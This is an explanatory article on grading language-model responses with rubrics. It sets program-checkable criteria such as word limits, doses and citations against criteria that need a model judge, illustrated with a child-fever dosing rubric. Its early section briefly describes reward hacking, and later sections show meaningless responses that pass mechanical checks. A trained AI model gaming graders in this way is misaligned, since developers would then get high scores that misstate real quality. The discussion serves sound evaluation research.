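# Separating mechanically checkable rubric criteria from criteria that need judgement

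## Rubrics, program checks and model judges

A rubric is a list of requirements for scoring a piece of work, such as a student's essay. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use rubrics to score the models' responses, both to measure how good a model is and to train it. A few lines of code can check mechanical requirements, such as a word limit or the presence of a particular number. Other requirements depend on meaning. No simple program can tell whether medical advice suits the patient, so a person or, more often, another language model has to decide. Separating the two kinds of requirement lets a developer give each to the grader that suits it, but makes the grading system more complicated.

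*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a paper about an open-source grading framework, distinguishes holistic rubrics, which give one overall score, from analytic rubrics, which score each requirement separately. Only an analytic rubric lets a program check some requirements and a model judge others. Each separately scored requirement is a criterion (papers also use rubric item, checklist item and constraint). A criterion has a weight, a number that sets how much it counts, and receives a verdict. The verdict is usually binary, 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it does not, but *Autorubric* also allows ordered scales, such as a rating from 1 to 5, and unordered categories.

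A criterion is checkable if a deterministic program, called a checker, can decide whether a response meets it. A checker always gives the same verdict on the same response. A judgement criterion depends on meaning or quality, and a developer prompts or trains a language model, called a judge, to decide it. Many papers call checkable criteria hard constraints and judgement criteria soft constraints. A hybrid grader sends some criteria to checkers and the rest to a judge, then combines the results. Both checkers and judges can give a false pass, which accepts a response that violates the criterion, or a false fail, which rejects a response that meets it.

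### The weighted score

The usual way to turn verdicts into one number is a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, multiply each criterion's weight by its verdict, add up the products and divide by the sum of the weights:

score = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a weight, v is a verdict and k is the number of criteria. If all the weights are positive, the score runs from 0, for a response that meets no criteria, to 1, for a response that meets them all. The division makes scores comparable between prompts whose rubrics differ in length or total weight. With equal weights, the score is the share of criteria met. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt with three requirements: the response must have exactly three bullet points, mention Paris and not contain the word "travel". A response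 that meets two of them scores 2/3, whereas it would score zero under an all-or-nothing rule.

The formula doesn't determine the weights, so someone has to choose them. Gunjal and colleagues had a language model label every criterion as Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall, then assigned those labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 by hand. A pitfall is an error to avoid, and they phrased pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), which keeps every weight above zero. Rao and Callison-Burch instead allow negative weights, so that an error subtracts from the total. Including negative weights in the denominator would shrink it and inflate the score, so they normally divide by the sum of the positive weights alone and set results below 0 to 0 and results above 1 to 1.

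The formula does not depend on where a verdict comes from. Gunjal and colleagues used a model judge for every verdict, but a program check could have supplied some of the same zeros and ones.

### Why rubrics entered model training

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to a prompt, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-reward responses more likely. Mathematics and code suit this method because a program can compare a final answer with the known one or run the code against tests. Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to training on such verifiable rewards. They work well partly because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned grader. Exploiting the grader, or reward hacking, means raising the reward without doing what the criterion was meant to ensure.

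A program can only partly check the answers to most other tasks. Dash and colleagues call these tasks partially verifiable. One prompt may set a length limit, forbid a word and ask a substantive question, and there may be no single reference answer. The common workaround was a reward model, a network that developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. Such networks need many comparisons, as Gunjal and colleagues point out, and they tend to reward superficial features such as length and formatting. A rubric makes the preference explicit as a list of criteria that a judge can check.

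Gunjal and colleagues treat the exact-answer reward as the smallest rubric, with one criterion, a weight of 1 and a program that matches the answer. Adding criteria extends the method to fields like medicine. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with rubrics of 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, their best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a version trained on a judge's plain 1-to-10 rating. For the best version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. The result therefore supports writing the criteria down more than it supports scoring each one separately and combining the scores with a weighted formula.

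Rubrics are useful even when a program can check the answer. A check on the final number alone gives full marks to a faulty derivation that happens to reach the right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that adds criteria penalizing spurious steps in mathematical reasoning. It concludes that rubric rewards complement verifiable rewards as well as substitute for them.

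### IFEval and grading by program alone

IFEval, a benchmark of whether language models follow instructions, is the historical model of purely programmatic grading. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, wanted to avoid both human graders, who are slow and expensive, and model judges, whose correctness nobody could guarantee. They therefore excluded requests that need judgement, such as "write with a funny tone", for which the standard is unclear, and kept 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify. These types cover keywords, response language, length, format, letter case and punctuation, among other things. Examples include writing at least 400 words, using an exact number of bullet points, putting the entire output in JSON (a structured data format) and avoiding commas.

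Zhou and colleagues made the test prompts by appending one to three of these instructions to a base request, using a language model to remove contradictory combinations and vary the phrasing, and editing the results by hand. One of the 541 final prompts asks for a funny, easily remembered name for a new time zone and tells the model to repeat the request before answering. A program can confirm the repetition, but the score doesn't depend on whether the name is funny.

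Even instructions of this sort have edge cases, and Zhou and colleagues concede that "very few instructions are 100% verifiable". A model that must end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, and the asterisks that mark bold type then cause a false fail in an exact text comparison. The benchmark therefore has a strict score and a loose one. Under the loose rule, a response passes if any of eight versions passes: the original, and copies that remove the bold and italic marks, the first line, the last line, or some combination of these. This corrects some false fails but also creates some false passes, since a response over the word limit may meet it once its first line is removed.

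In 2023, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, followed every instruction in 76.89% of prompts under the strict rule and 79.30% under the loose one. PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored 43.07% and 46.95%. The loose rule raised scores by two to four points, a small difference compared with the gap of more than 30 points between the models.

It matters more now that the leading models sit close together near the ceiling. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, listed 64 models in June 2026, with the best open model at 0.950. LLM Reference, a similar tracker, showed a top score of 96.8 in autumn 2026. Just behind came LFM3-1.7B from the company Liquid AI, a model of about 1.7 billion parameters going by its name, at 96.66. Liquid AI reported that figure itself, and the tracker records no test settings for the leading entry, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.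 *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) contains a forecast that the spread among the top ten will fall below 3 points by December 2027. Researchers have also moved on to harder tests of the same design. One is the IFBench of Pyatkin and colleagues, which has 58 types of constraint, each with its own verification function, according to *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026). (Peng and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated test of reward models.)

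Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) object in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that a model can write incoherent nonsense and still score well on IFEval, as long as it avoids commas and the forbidden letters. They seem right that a high total score doesn't show that a response is useful, but the individual verdicts, such as that a response contains no commas, are still correct. They propose ComplexConstraints, a benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria that experts wrote and a model judges. In June 2026 the best model on it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met all the criteria on only 40.4% of tasks. Mehta and colleagues work for Surge AI, which publishes the benchmark, and they have an interest in the case for expert rubrics.

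The low figure is also partly due to the number of criteria per prompt. Their prompts have a median of 19 criteria, and a model that met each of 19 independent criteria 95% of the time would meet all of them only about 38% of the time. IFEval prompts have only one to three instructions, which reduces the score far less, so the gap between 97% and 40% does not measure how much harder judgement criteria are.

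### A running example

Suppose that a parent asks a chatbot what to do about fever in a child who weighs 14 kg. A rubric for the response might look like this:

| | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has at most 150 words | 1 |
| 2 | Gives warning signs in a bulleted list | 1 |
| 3 | States a single paracetamol dose of 210 mg | 2 |
| 4 | Cites a source that exists | 1 |
| 5 | Names stiff neck as a warning sign | 1 |
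| 6 | Is clinically appropriate | 6 |
| 7 | Is clear to a parent | 4 |
| 8 | Gives adequate reasoning for the advice | 4 |

The example is an illustration. It comes from no dataset, and another author could defend different weights.

The dose has an official basis. Perth Children's Hospital's *Paracetamol*, a prescribing monograph last reviewed in January 2024, sets the oral dose for children from four weeks of age at 15 mg per kilogram every four to six hours, with a maximum of 60 mg per kilogram a day. For a 14 kg child, that is 210 mg a dose and at most 840 mg a day, or four doses. bpac, a New Zealand publisher of prescribing advice, gives the same rule, and WHO's *Guidelines on the pharmacological treatment of persisting pain in children* also use 15 mg per kilogram.

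For British parents, the NHS's *About paracetamol for children* sets the dose by age and advises 7.5 ml of infant liquid for a child of two or three, which is 180 mg at 120 mg per 5 ml. *Paracetamol*, the UK government's notice on the change to children's doses, says that dosing by body weight is standard in hospitals but not always practical for parents at home. A checker that looks for 210 mg would therefore fail a response that follows the NHS advice, and the fault would be in the answer key rather than the program. The running example uses the weight-based rule, so its expected answer remains 210 mg.

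The weights add up to 20. A response could meet criteria 1 to 5 but be muddled, give no good reasons and tell the parent to wait too long before calling a doctor. It would earn 1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6 points, a score of 0.30. Another response could run to 180 words, put the warning signs in an ordinary paragraph and cite nothing, but state the right dose, mention stiff neck and be sound, clear and well reasoned. It would earn 2 + 1 + 6 + 4 + 4 = 17 points, a score of 0.85. Each response meets five of the eight criteria, so with equal weights both would score 0.625.

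The division between criteria a program can check and criteria that need a model judge is less clear than it looks in the table. For example, a search for "stiff neck" also accepts a response that tells the parent to ignore one. The share of the grading that programs can do depends on how it is measured, since they might take five of the eight criteria here but only 30% of the weight. Splitting the grading is worth the trouble only if programs decide their criteria more accurately than the judge would have, or leave less room for reward hacking, by enough to make a noticeable difference to the final score or the trained model.

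## What a program can check: format, length, numbers, citations and required elements

A program can check a criterion only if it has all the information the check depends on. To check a word limit, it needs only the response. To check the dose in the fever example, it also needs the expected answer, 210 mg, which somebody has to work out and store in advance. To check a cited article, it has to query a source outside the rubric, such as a library catalogue or the web. Each extra input can be wrong even if the program has no bugs, as the NHS's age-based dosing showed with the stored 210 mg.

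*Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks verification schemes by where their standard comes from. Checking a response against a rule taken from the text of the task, such as a pattern or a data schema, guarantees only that the response matches the rule. A stronger check uses a known correct answer or a measurement from a source independent of the model under test, so a pass means that the checked item is correct. In four case studies, on mathematics, behaviour monitoring, medical diagnosis and code, Yin traced every failure to the standard rather than the program that applied it. These are Yin's own cases, but wrong answer keys have also been found elsewhere. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, reports that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark, were wrong.

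Yin adds that such checks can confirm what a response contains but can't show that nothing is missing. A program may find "stiff neck" in the fever response, but that doesn't show whether the response and the rubric both left out another warning sign.

### Format and length

To check a word limit, a program removes the markup, such as the asterisks around bold text, then splits the text and counts the pieces:

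```
text  = response without markup
words = text split at spaces and line breaks
pass if count(words) <= 150
```

Errors in checking a 150-word limit come from how the program counts words. A twenty-word reference at the end pushes a 140-word answer over the limit, which is a false fail if the rubric writer meant to limit only the advice. The program also counts two words joined by a slash or an unspaced dash as one, so a 155-word response can pass. These errors don't matter for a 90-word response, and near the limit the rubric writer can prevent most of them by putting the counting rule in the criterion ("at most 150 words, not counting sources").

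Format checks use a parser, a program that breaks text into its structural parts. If a criterion requires JSON, the checker tries to parse the response, looks for the required fields and confirms that each holds the right type of value. A common false failure occurs when the model wraps correct data in the marks that make a chat window display it as code. Stripping those marks before parsing prevents this, although a strict rubric author might say that the response did break the rule.

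To check for a bulleted list, the program looks for consecutive lines that start with a bullet mark. It wrongly fails lists that use an unusual symbol. Wrong passes are a more serious problem in the fever example, where criterion 2 asks for *warning signs* in a bulleted list. A response that puts the dosing steps in bullets and the warning signs in a paragraph passes the check but violates the criterion. This happens because the criterion combines a mechanical format requirement with a content requirement that needs judgement.

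To check for forbidden words, the rubric author has to choose between matching whole words and matching any run of letters. A search for the letters "ill" also finds "will", while a whole-word search for "travel" misses "travelling". Even a correct match can fail a response that serves the purpose of the ban. For example, a ban on the word "aspirin", meant to stop a model from recommending it for children, fails a response that warns a parent never to give it to a child.

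These checks are still the safest to hand to a program because they depend on nothing outside the response. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026) build checkers from prompts before training starts. They use code to check length limits, counts, required or forbidden strings, formatting rules and surface structure, and a model to check requirements about meaning.

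### Numbers

To check a number, the program extracts it with its unit, converts it to the unit of the stored answer, and compares the two within a tolerance. A plain search for the text "210 mg" skips the first two steps, with the results shown below.

| Text in the response | Search for "210 mg" | Extraction with unit conversion | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give 210 mg | pass | pass | pass |
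| Give 0.21 g | fail | pass | pass |
| Give 8.75 ml of the 120 mg per 5 ml suspension | fail | pass, if the program uses the concentration | pass |
| Give 1210 mg | pass | fail | fail |
| Do not give 210 mg | pass | pass | fail |

The volume is the hardest to check. The program must recognize that "120 mg per 5 ml" is a concentration, not a dose, then calculate 8.75 ml × 120 mg / 5 ml = 210 mg. If the response gives a volume but no concentration, the program can't check the volume, because paracetamol suspensions come in more than one strength.

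Better conversion doesn't help with the last row, where the number is right and the sentence forbids it. A similar difficulty arises whenever a response contains several numbers. A good answer may mention 15 mg per kilogram, 210 mg a dose and 840 mg a day. If the checker passes a response when *any* number equals 210 mg, a response that offers three different doses passes as long as one is right. If it takes only the first number, it fails a response that opens with the daily maximum. In pseudocode, the step that causes the trouble looks harmless:

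```
for each quantity in the response:
    dose = quantity converted to mg
    if dose is the recommended single dose      # needs reading
       and |dose - 210| <= tolerance:
        pass
fail
```

Mathematics datasets avoid this by telling the model to put its final answer in a marked box, which the program can find. A developer could likewise require a line that starts with "Dose:" and contains nothing else. This makes the check reliable, but the rubric then fails correct responses written in ordinary prose, and a parent has no use for the extra line. Even with a box, scores can depend on how the program extracts the answer. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the choice of extraction method alone shifted scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

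The tolerance also needs thought, and can be absolute, such as 5 mg either way, or relative, such as 1%. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four widely used checkers for mathematical answers, one of which had a relative tolerance of 0.01%. That checker rejected every answer that was off by one if the correct answer was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer it could process if the correct answer was 10,000 or more, because 1 is 0.01% of 10,000. A single average error rate would not have shown that the result depended on the size of the correct answer.

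For the dose, storing a short list of acceptable answers is safer than storing one answer with a wide tolerance. The NHS's 180 mg is 14% below 210 mg, and a tolerance of 15% in both directions would accept it but would also accept 240 mg, which is about 17 mg per kilogram instead of 15.

### How often answer matching rejects correct answers

Most measurements of these errors come from mathematics, where developers use answer matching to compute rewards. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers to problems from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. Almost every answer that the checkers accepted was correct, but they also rejected some correct answers. On average, one checker rejected 14% of them, which is the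 figure the paper highlights, and the other two rejected about 7% and 8%.

For example, the checkers rejected 45° where the answer key had π/4, and a formula written out in full where the key used a standard abbreviation. Huang and colleagues also found that the checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. They attribute this to the complicated problems that only strong models solve, whose answers can take more forms.

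Outside mathematics, the checkers did much worse. On WebInstruct-Verified, a dataset that includes questions from physics and finance, the same three programs rejected between 42% and 65% of correct answers. Rubric criteria about doses, dates or prices are probably more like these questions than like competition mathematics, because their answers have units and appear in sentences. Checkers are therefore likely to reject more correct answers under a general rubric than they did in mathematics, unless the rubric prescribes how the model must write the number.

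Other studies report very different rates of false fails, partly because they divide by different totals. Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, counted 52 false fails and no false passes among 500 answers. In one case the checker rejected 0.028672 when the expected answer was 448/15625, which is the same number. Their rate of 10.4% is a share of all answers, right and wrong, so the program must have rejected at least 10.4% of the correct ones.

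In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked only at rejections. Of 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong, two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those confirmed all but one. The abstract loosely says that over 38% of responses suffer from false negatives (false fails), which could be misread as a share of all responses rather than of rejections. Suppose that a model answers 800 of 1,000 problems correctly and the checker rejects 10% of those 800, along with all 200 wrong answers. Of the 280 rejections, 80, or 29%, are mistakes. This share rises as the model improves, even if the checker stays the same.

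According to Xu and colleagues, these errors occur most often because the response or the stored answer contains ordinary words, followed by differences in formatting and notation. Many of the errors have trivial causes. Xin took nearly 5,000 correct answers, rewrote each without changing its mathematical meaning, and recorded whether the four checkers still accepted them. The rewritten answers were still correct, so every rejection was an error and nobody had to label anything. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. For the default setting of Math-Verify, a popular library, spaces and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough to cause one.

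Real models don't produce all these variants equally often, so 53.8% is not the rate to expect in use. The result still matters to anyone writing a checker, because trimming a full stop takes one line of code and the same test is easy to run on a dose or a date. One of the four programs also could not process about 13% of inputs and returned no verdict on them. Every grader needs a rule for that case, and counting a crash as a fail adds to the false fails.

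Programs can be too strict or too lenient, and Gupta and Joshi find that the direction depends on what a program compares. Matching against one stored answer rejects correct alternatives. Code tests accept faulty programs that happen to handle the limited number of inputs tested. When researchers gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, the measured success rates of models fell by as much as 19 to 29%. A search for a required phrase can also be too lenient, because it checks a small part of the response and ignores the rest.

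### Citations

The term "citation accuracy" often covers three questions: whether the identifier, such as a web address or a journal article's DOI, leads to anything, whether the title and authors match a real work, and whether that work supports the claim. A program can answer the first two, but the third depends on what the claim and the cited work mean.

To check a citation's identifier, a program extracts it from the response, sends a request and records whether content comes back. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to every link in a report and scores the link 1 if the page is accessible and 0 after an error, a timeout or a refusal. This rule wrongly fails real pages that are behind a paywall or on sites that block automated visitors. The most common false pass is a working identifier that belongs to a different article from the one the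 response names.

Matching the title and authors catches those cases:

```
record = catalogue entry for the identifier or title
if the lookup failed:                      undecided
if there is no record:                     fail
if the title is similar enough
   and the first author's surname matches: pass
otherwise:                                 fail
```

A citation check should compare both the author names and the title. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a study in which Walters and Wilder checked 636 references from older OpenAI models by hand. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, often by combining real authors with invented titles. A check on the names alone would have passed many of these. A check on the title alone is also unreliable when the title is as short as "Paracetamol", which could match many documents. Title checks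 can also reject real references when the title has been translated, is missing its subtitle or changed between preprint and journal.

The "undecided" line in the pseudocode can cover a large share of cases. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) sorts citations into existing, fabricated and unresolved. Under its baseline prompt, 46% of Claude Sonnet's citations and 48% of GPT-4o's were unresolved. A manual audit of 35 unresolved citations found that 16 were fabricated and 4 existed, while 15 remained undecided. A checker limited to pass or fail would therefore wrongly fail at least 4 of the 35 if it failed them all, and wrongly pass at least 16 if it passed them all. Failing unresolved citations looks like the better default, but it is better still to return a third verdict and refer those citations to a person or a second catalogue.

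The same lookup can also give different results over time because pages disappear and catalogues grow. A citation that passes in March may fail in June. A developer who wants repeatable scores has to save each result with its date.

Several studies from 2026 measure separately whether a cited source exists and whether it supports the claim, and the gap between the two rates is wide. Onweller and colleagues gave 14 models 130 research questions and analysed the citations in their reports. A parser paired each link with the sentences it was meant to support. After a check that the link worked, a language model judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and then whether it supported the facts. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant. The share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 39%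 for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked, but the cited pages supported only 48% of its claims.

Some of this gap may come from strict rules. The judge had instructions to count uncertain cases as unsupported, and the parser attributed every uncited sentence before a link to that link, which may not be what the model meant. These rules don't explain why support fell as the models searched more. When the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support score dropped from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 80% to 58%. The scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, so a grader that only tested links would not have detected the decline.

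In biomedicine, *OpenBioRQ* (2026) finds that almost every citation exists, but that 15.9% of the real ones don't support their claims. This figure is uncertain, partly because the judge was a language model that read only the title and abstract, so it could miss support in the body of an article. In a preliminary check, non-specialists flagged fewer citations and agreed only modestly with the model (0.29 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Two language models agreed with each other much better (0.755), but that may only mean that they make similar mistakes.

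Checking that cited sources exist is still worthwhile, even for models that can search the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that such models fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. It argues that measures of how well sources support claims overstate reliability unless someone first checks that the sources exist. The mechanical check should therefore come first, so that the judge assesses only citations whose sources can be read.

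Criterion 4 in the fever example, "Cites a source that exists", covers only what a program can check, so a real article on back pain would satisfy it. An author who also wants the source to support the dose has to write a separate criterion and give the judge the source's text.

### Required elements

A required element can be a string, meaning an exact sequence of characters, or a proposition, meaning something the response has to assert. Programs are good at checking for strings. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for a sentence with the word "dense". The program converts the response to lower case and searches for the word. Code is a better grader than a language model for strings, since language models struggle with discrete properties such as whether a text contains the letter R at least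 three times.

Criterion 5, "Names stiff neck as a warning sign", looks similar but requires the response to make a claim, not just contain a phrase. A search for "stiff neck" would wrongly fail a response that says "Your child cannot bend the neck" and wrongly pass one that tells the parent to ignore a stiff neck.

The obvious repairs introduce new errors. An author can add "neck stiffness" and "cannot bend the neck" to the list of accepted phrases, but parents and models have many other ways to describe the symptom, such as saying that a child cries when someone moves their chin towards their chest. A looser pattern that accepts "neck" near "bend" also accepts "she can bend her neck normally". The program could exclude denials by rejecting any match with "not" in the same sentence, but it would then fail "Do not wait if your child has a stiff neck", which is advice the criterion should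 reward.

When a program searches a response for a proposition, longer lists and better patterns reduce the error rate, and for a narrow criterion they may reduce it enough. An author can tell whether they do only by testing the pattern on a few dozen responses that people have already labelled.

By this stricter reading, a program can check fewer of the fever criteria than the table shows. It can check the word limit, whether the source exists, and the dose if the response gives it in a fixed place. The list of warning signs and the stiff neck criterion need at least some judgement. The mechanically checkable share of the rubric's weight drops from 30% to 20%.

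### Responses that pass every check and are nonsense

Even when every verdict is correct, the checks together may fail to measure what matters. Mehta and colleagues criticize IFEval on these grounds, since incoherent text can pass it. They argue that its design should have started from the ability it is meant to measure, not from what a program could verify. Better code would not answer this objection, because it concerns validity, the degree to which a score reflects what it is supposed to reflect.

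*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training models to follow instructions, gives several examples of meaningless responses that pass a program's checks. One prompt asks for a blog title inside double angle brackets, and the program looks for matching brackets, so a response containing only the placeholder "<<title>>" passes. Similarly, "p p p" meets a requirement to use a letter three times. Neither is strictly a false pass, because each response does what the check requires. The people who wrote the instructions assumed the text would be meaningful and didn't think to ask for that.

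Viswanathan and colleagues show the same problem in their own data. A user asks for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?", and the checklist gives equal weight to two criteria, that the text is in Spanish and that it translates the sentence accurately and completely. One response is a correct translation. Another starts with a few Spanish words and then turns into fragments of other languages and stray symbols. The program gave both responses 100 out of 100. The judge, which scored each criterion, gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0.

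Defenders of checkers usually say they were never meant to be used alone, which is a fair defence for graders that combine them with a model's judgement. Viswanathan and colleagues average the program's result with the judge's score on each criterion that has a program. Weng and colleagues combine the code score with two scores from a language model, one for the rubric and one for general quality. Guo and colleagues require the response to pass all the scripts, all the criteria that a model judges, and a model's check that the response fulfils the user's intent.

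The defence is weaker for benchmarks. IFEval deliberately excludes criteria that need judgement, but leaderboards publish its result as a score for instruction following, without a judge's score alongside it.

Adding a judge doesn't completely remove the problem either, because the score depends heavily on how the grader combines the verdicts. If the program in the translation example covered only the first criterion, the garbled text received 50 points for being in Spanish and 0 for accuracy, or 25 out of 100 overall. Under the equal weighting that Weng and colleagues use to rank responses, nonsense that passes every code check and scores zero from the model still gets a third of the maximum score. Only the all-or-nothing rule of Guo and colleagues gives the nonsense zero, but it also gives zero to a good response with one small fault.

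The judge can miss the nonsense too. When Viswanathan and colleagues had a judge give one overall score without a checklist, it also gave the garbled translation 100. A judge that had to decide specific criteria caught the error. Any rubric that relies heavily on program checks should probably include a separate criterion such as "Is the text coherent?", which is easy to add and guards against such errors.

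### Rewriting a criterion so that a program can check it

A rubric author who prefers programs to judges can replace a vague criterion with a countable one, for example by changing "The response is concise" to "The response has fewer than 150 words". Repeated runs of the grader will then give the same result, and the model under test has an explicit limit to meet.

Replacing "concise" with "under 150 words" changes what the criterion measures. A concise text has no more words than its content needs, but a word limit ignores content. A 140-word response that makes the same point three times passes, while a 170-word response that covers the dose, the daily maximum, the warning signs and a question about other medicines fails, even if every sentence is needed. The limit also passes a response of 149 words and fails one of 150, a difference no reader would notice. Attempts to make clarity checkable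 have similar problems, since a rule against words of more than three syllables, for example, would ban "paracetamol".

Viswanathan and colleagues avoid such substitutions. Their instructions call for code only when a program can verify the requirement exactly. For example, the question "Is the text concise" in one of their checklists has no code score. Weng and colleagues also refuse to convert requirements about meaning into checkers.

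Breaking a criterion into smaller parts can go wrong too. The standard advice is that each criterion should test one thing, but Mehta and colleagues warn that applying it literally makes scores worse. They recommend stopping at the smallest unit that still means something. For example, an author could split "states a single paracetamol dose of 210 mg" into three searches, for "210", "mg" and "paracetamol". The sentence "Give 210 ml of paracetamol, based on 15 mg per kilogram" passes all three, but with the 120 mg per 5 ml suspension it describes a dose of 5,040 mg.

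A rubric author can make a vague criterion more precise without making it mechanical, and still leave the verdict to a judge. Mehta and colleagues describe a criterion that a poem should "avoid alliteration", which led the judge to object to "his heart". After the author specified poetic alliteration, the repetition of initial stressed consonant sounds, the judge gave the right verdict both on a text that met the criterion and on one that did not. Their procedure is to grade a reference response by hand, confirm that the judge agrees, then edit the response so that the correct verdict changes and confirm that the judge's verdict changes too. A more precise version of "concise" might be "No sentence repeats information or could be removed without losing advice that the parent needs".

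This precision doesn't help if the rubric's author has misread the request. Mehta and colleagues describe a user who wants to improve their Spanish and, in the same message, fluently summarizes an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A criterion based on the literal words would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. An author looking for something a program can verify is more likely to make this mistake, because vocabulary lists are easy to count.

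Rewriting a criterion as a numeric check does no harm when the number was part of the request. If a user asks for an answer of under 150 words, a program should check that limit. If the rubric's author chose the number as a substitute for a quality, people can label a sample of responses for that quality, and the author can count how often the program's results differ from their labels. If they differ often, the judge should use the criterion's original wording instead.

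## What needs a judge: clinical appropriateness, clarity and adequacy of reasoning

Criteria 6 to 8 of the fever rubric, worth 14 of the 20 points, assess whether the response is clinically appropriate, clear to a parent and adequately reasoned. No simple program can decide these directly, but a developer could try a proxy, meaning something countable that tends to accompany the quality. The obvious candidates are guideline keywords, a readability formula and the number of stated reasons. None of these measures whether the advice suits the patient, whether the parent can understand it or whether the reasoning steps support the conclusion.

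### Clinical appropriateness

To decide whether advice is appropriate, a program would need a description of the patient (age, weight, symptoms, other illnesses and current medicines), a description of what the response recommends and under what conditions, and rules that connect the two. Some of this is possible when the data are structured. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents that work in electronic health records. Programs check the record after the agent has finished, so they can confirm that it contains a required entry, and a rubric covers the agent's reasoning and documentation. A parent's message to a chatbot, however, is ordinary prose and usually leaves out much of what a doctor would ask about.

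Suppose that the parent adds that the child has already had four doses of 210 mg today, and that a checker looks for three phrases from the dosing guideline. This response contains all of them:

> The dose of paracetamol is 15 mg per kilogram every four to six hours, up to 60 mg per kilogram a day. Five hours have passed, so give her another 210 mg now.

The guideline phrases are correct, but a fifth dose would bring the day's total to 1,050 mg, and the maximum for this child is 840 mg. A developer could write a program that adds up the doses, but it would miss any paracetamol the child had also taken in a cold remedy, unless the developer had thought of that too.

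The right advice also depends on the country. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their criteria for Japan with physicians' help and compared the adapted criteria with a plain machine translation. In one case, a response told a person with chest pain to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number. It scored 0.84 under the adapted criteria but 0.51 under the translated ones, which required Brazilian emergency numbers and penalized the response for not mentioning aspirin. Of 54 responses from 18 models, none met the translated criterion on emergency calls and 48 met the adapted one. A program can check whether a response contains a given number, but someone must first decide which number is right for the patient.

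### Clarity

A program that decided whether a text is clear would need a model of the reader: which words a parent knows, what they want to do and what they would do after reading. Readability formulas replace the reader with counts of words and syllables. *The Biased Oracle* (2025), a study of how understandable and empathetic models' medical explanations are, gives the widely used Flesch-Kincaid formula as:

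grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The result is a US school grade, and a common target for patient information is grade 8 or lower. The formula gives the wrong answer for both of these texts:

| Text | Words, sentences, syllables | Grade | Meets the target | Clear to a parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it if she is hot. If not, do not. Give it once more when it wears off, but not if she had it. Go in if she is bad. | 30, 4, 30 | −0.9 | yes | no |
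| Paracetamol reduces fever. Call a doctor immediately if your daughter develops a stiff neck. | 14, 2, 29 | 11.6 | no | yes |

The text that meets the target never says what "it" is, how much to give or what counts as "bad".

Other formulas don't solve the problem, and they often contradict one another. *PlainPairs* (2026), which presents a collection of US medicine labels, cites a study of the patient guides for 53 new drugs. It found that 77% of the guides met a grade-8 target by Flesch-Kincaid, but only 11% did by the Gunning Fog index and 9% by the Fry graph. A developer could therefore largely decide the result by choosing the formula. In *Making Knowledge Accessible* (2025), Flesch-Kincaid rated biomedical texts simplified by the model Qwen as easier than texts written by people (grade 11.45 against 12.70). The Dale-Chall formula, which counts words missing from a list of familiar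 ones, rated the human texts as much easier (9.40 against 12.39).

Readers' ratings are a better test. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) compared eight formulas with people's ratings of how readable texts were to the general public. People gave one summary 4.05 out of 5, but most formulas placed it at college level or above, probably because it contained terms such as "acute respiratory distress syndrome". All five language models in the comparison tracked the human ratings more closely than any formula did.

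A readability formula also doesn't measure whether the text answers the reader's question. This matters if a developer uses the formula as a reward. *RephQA* (2025) found that training on a readability reward made health answers markedly simpler but often less accurate, and it gives examples of simpler answers that left out key facts.

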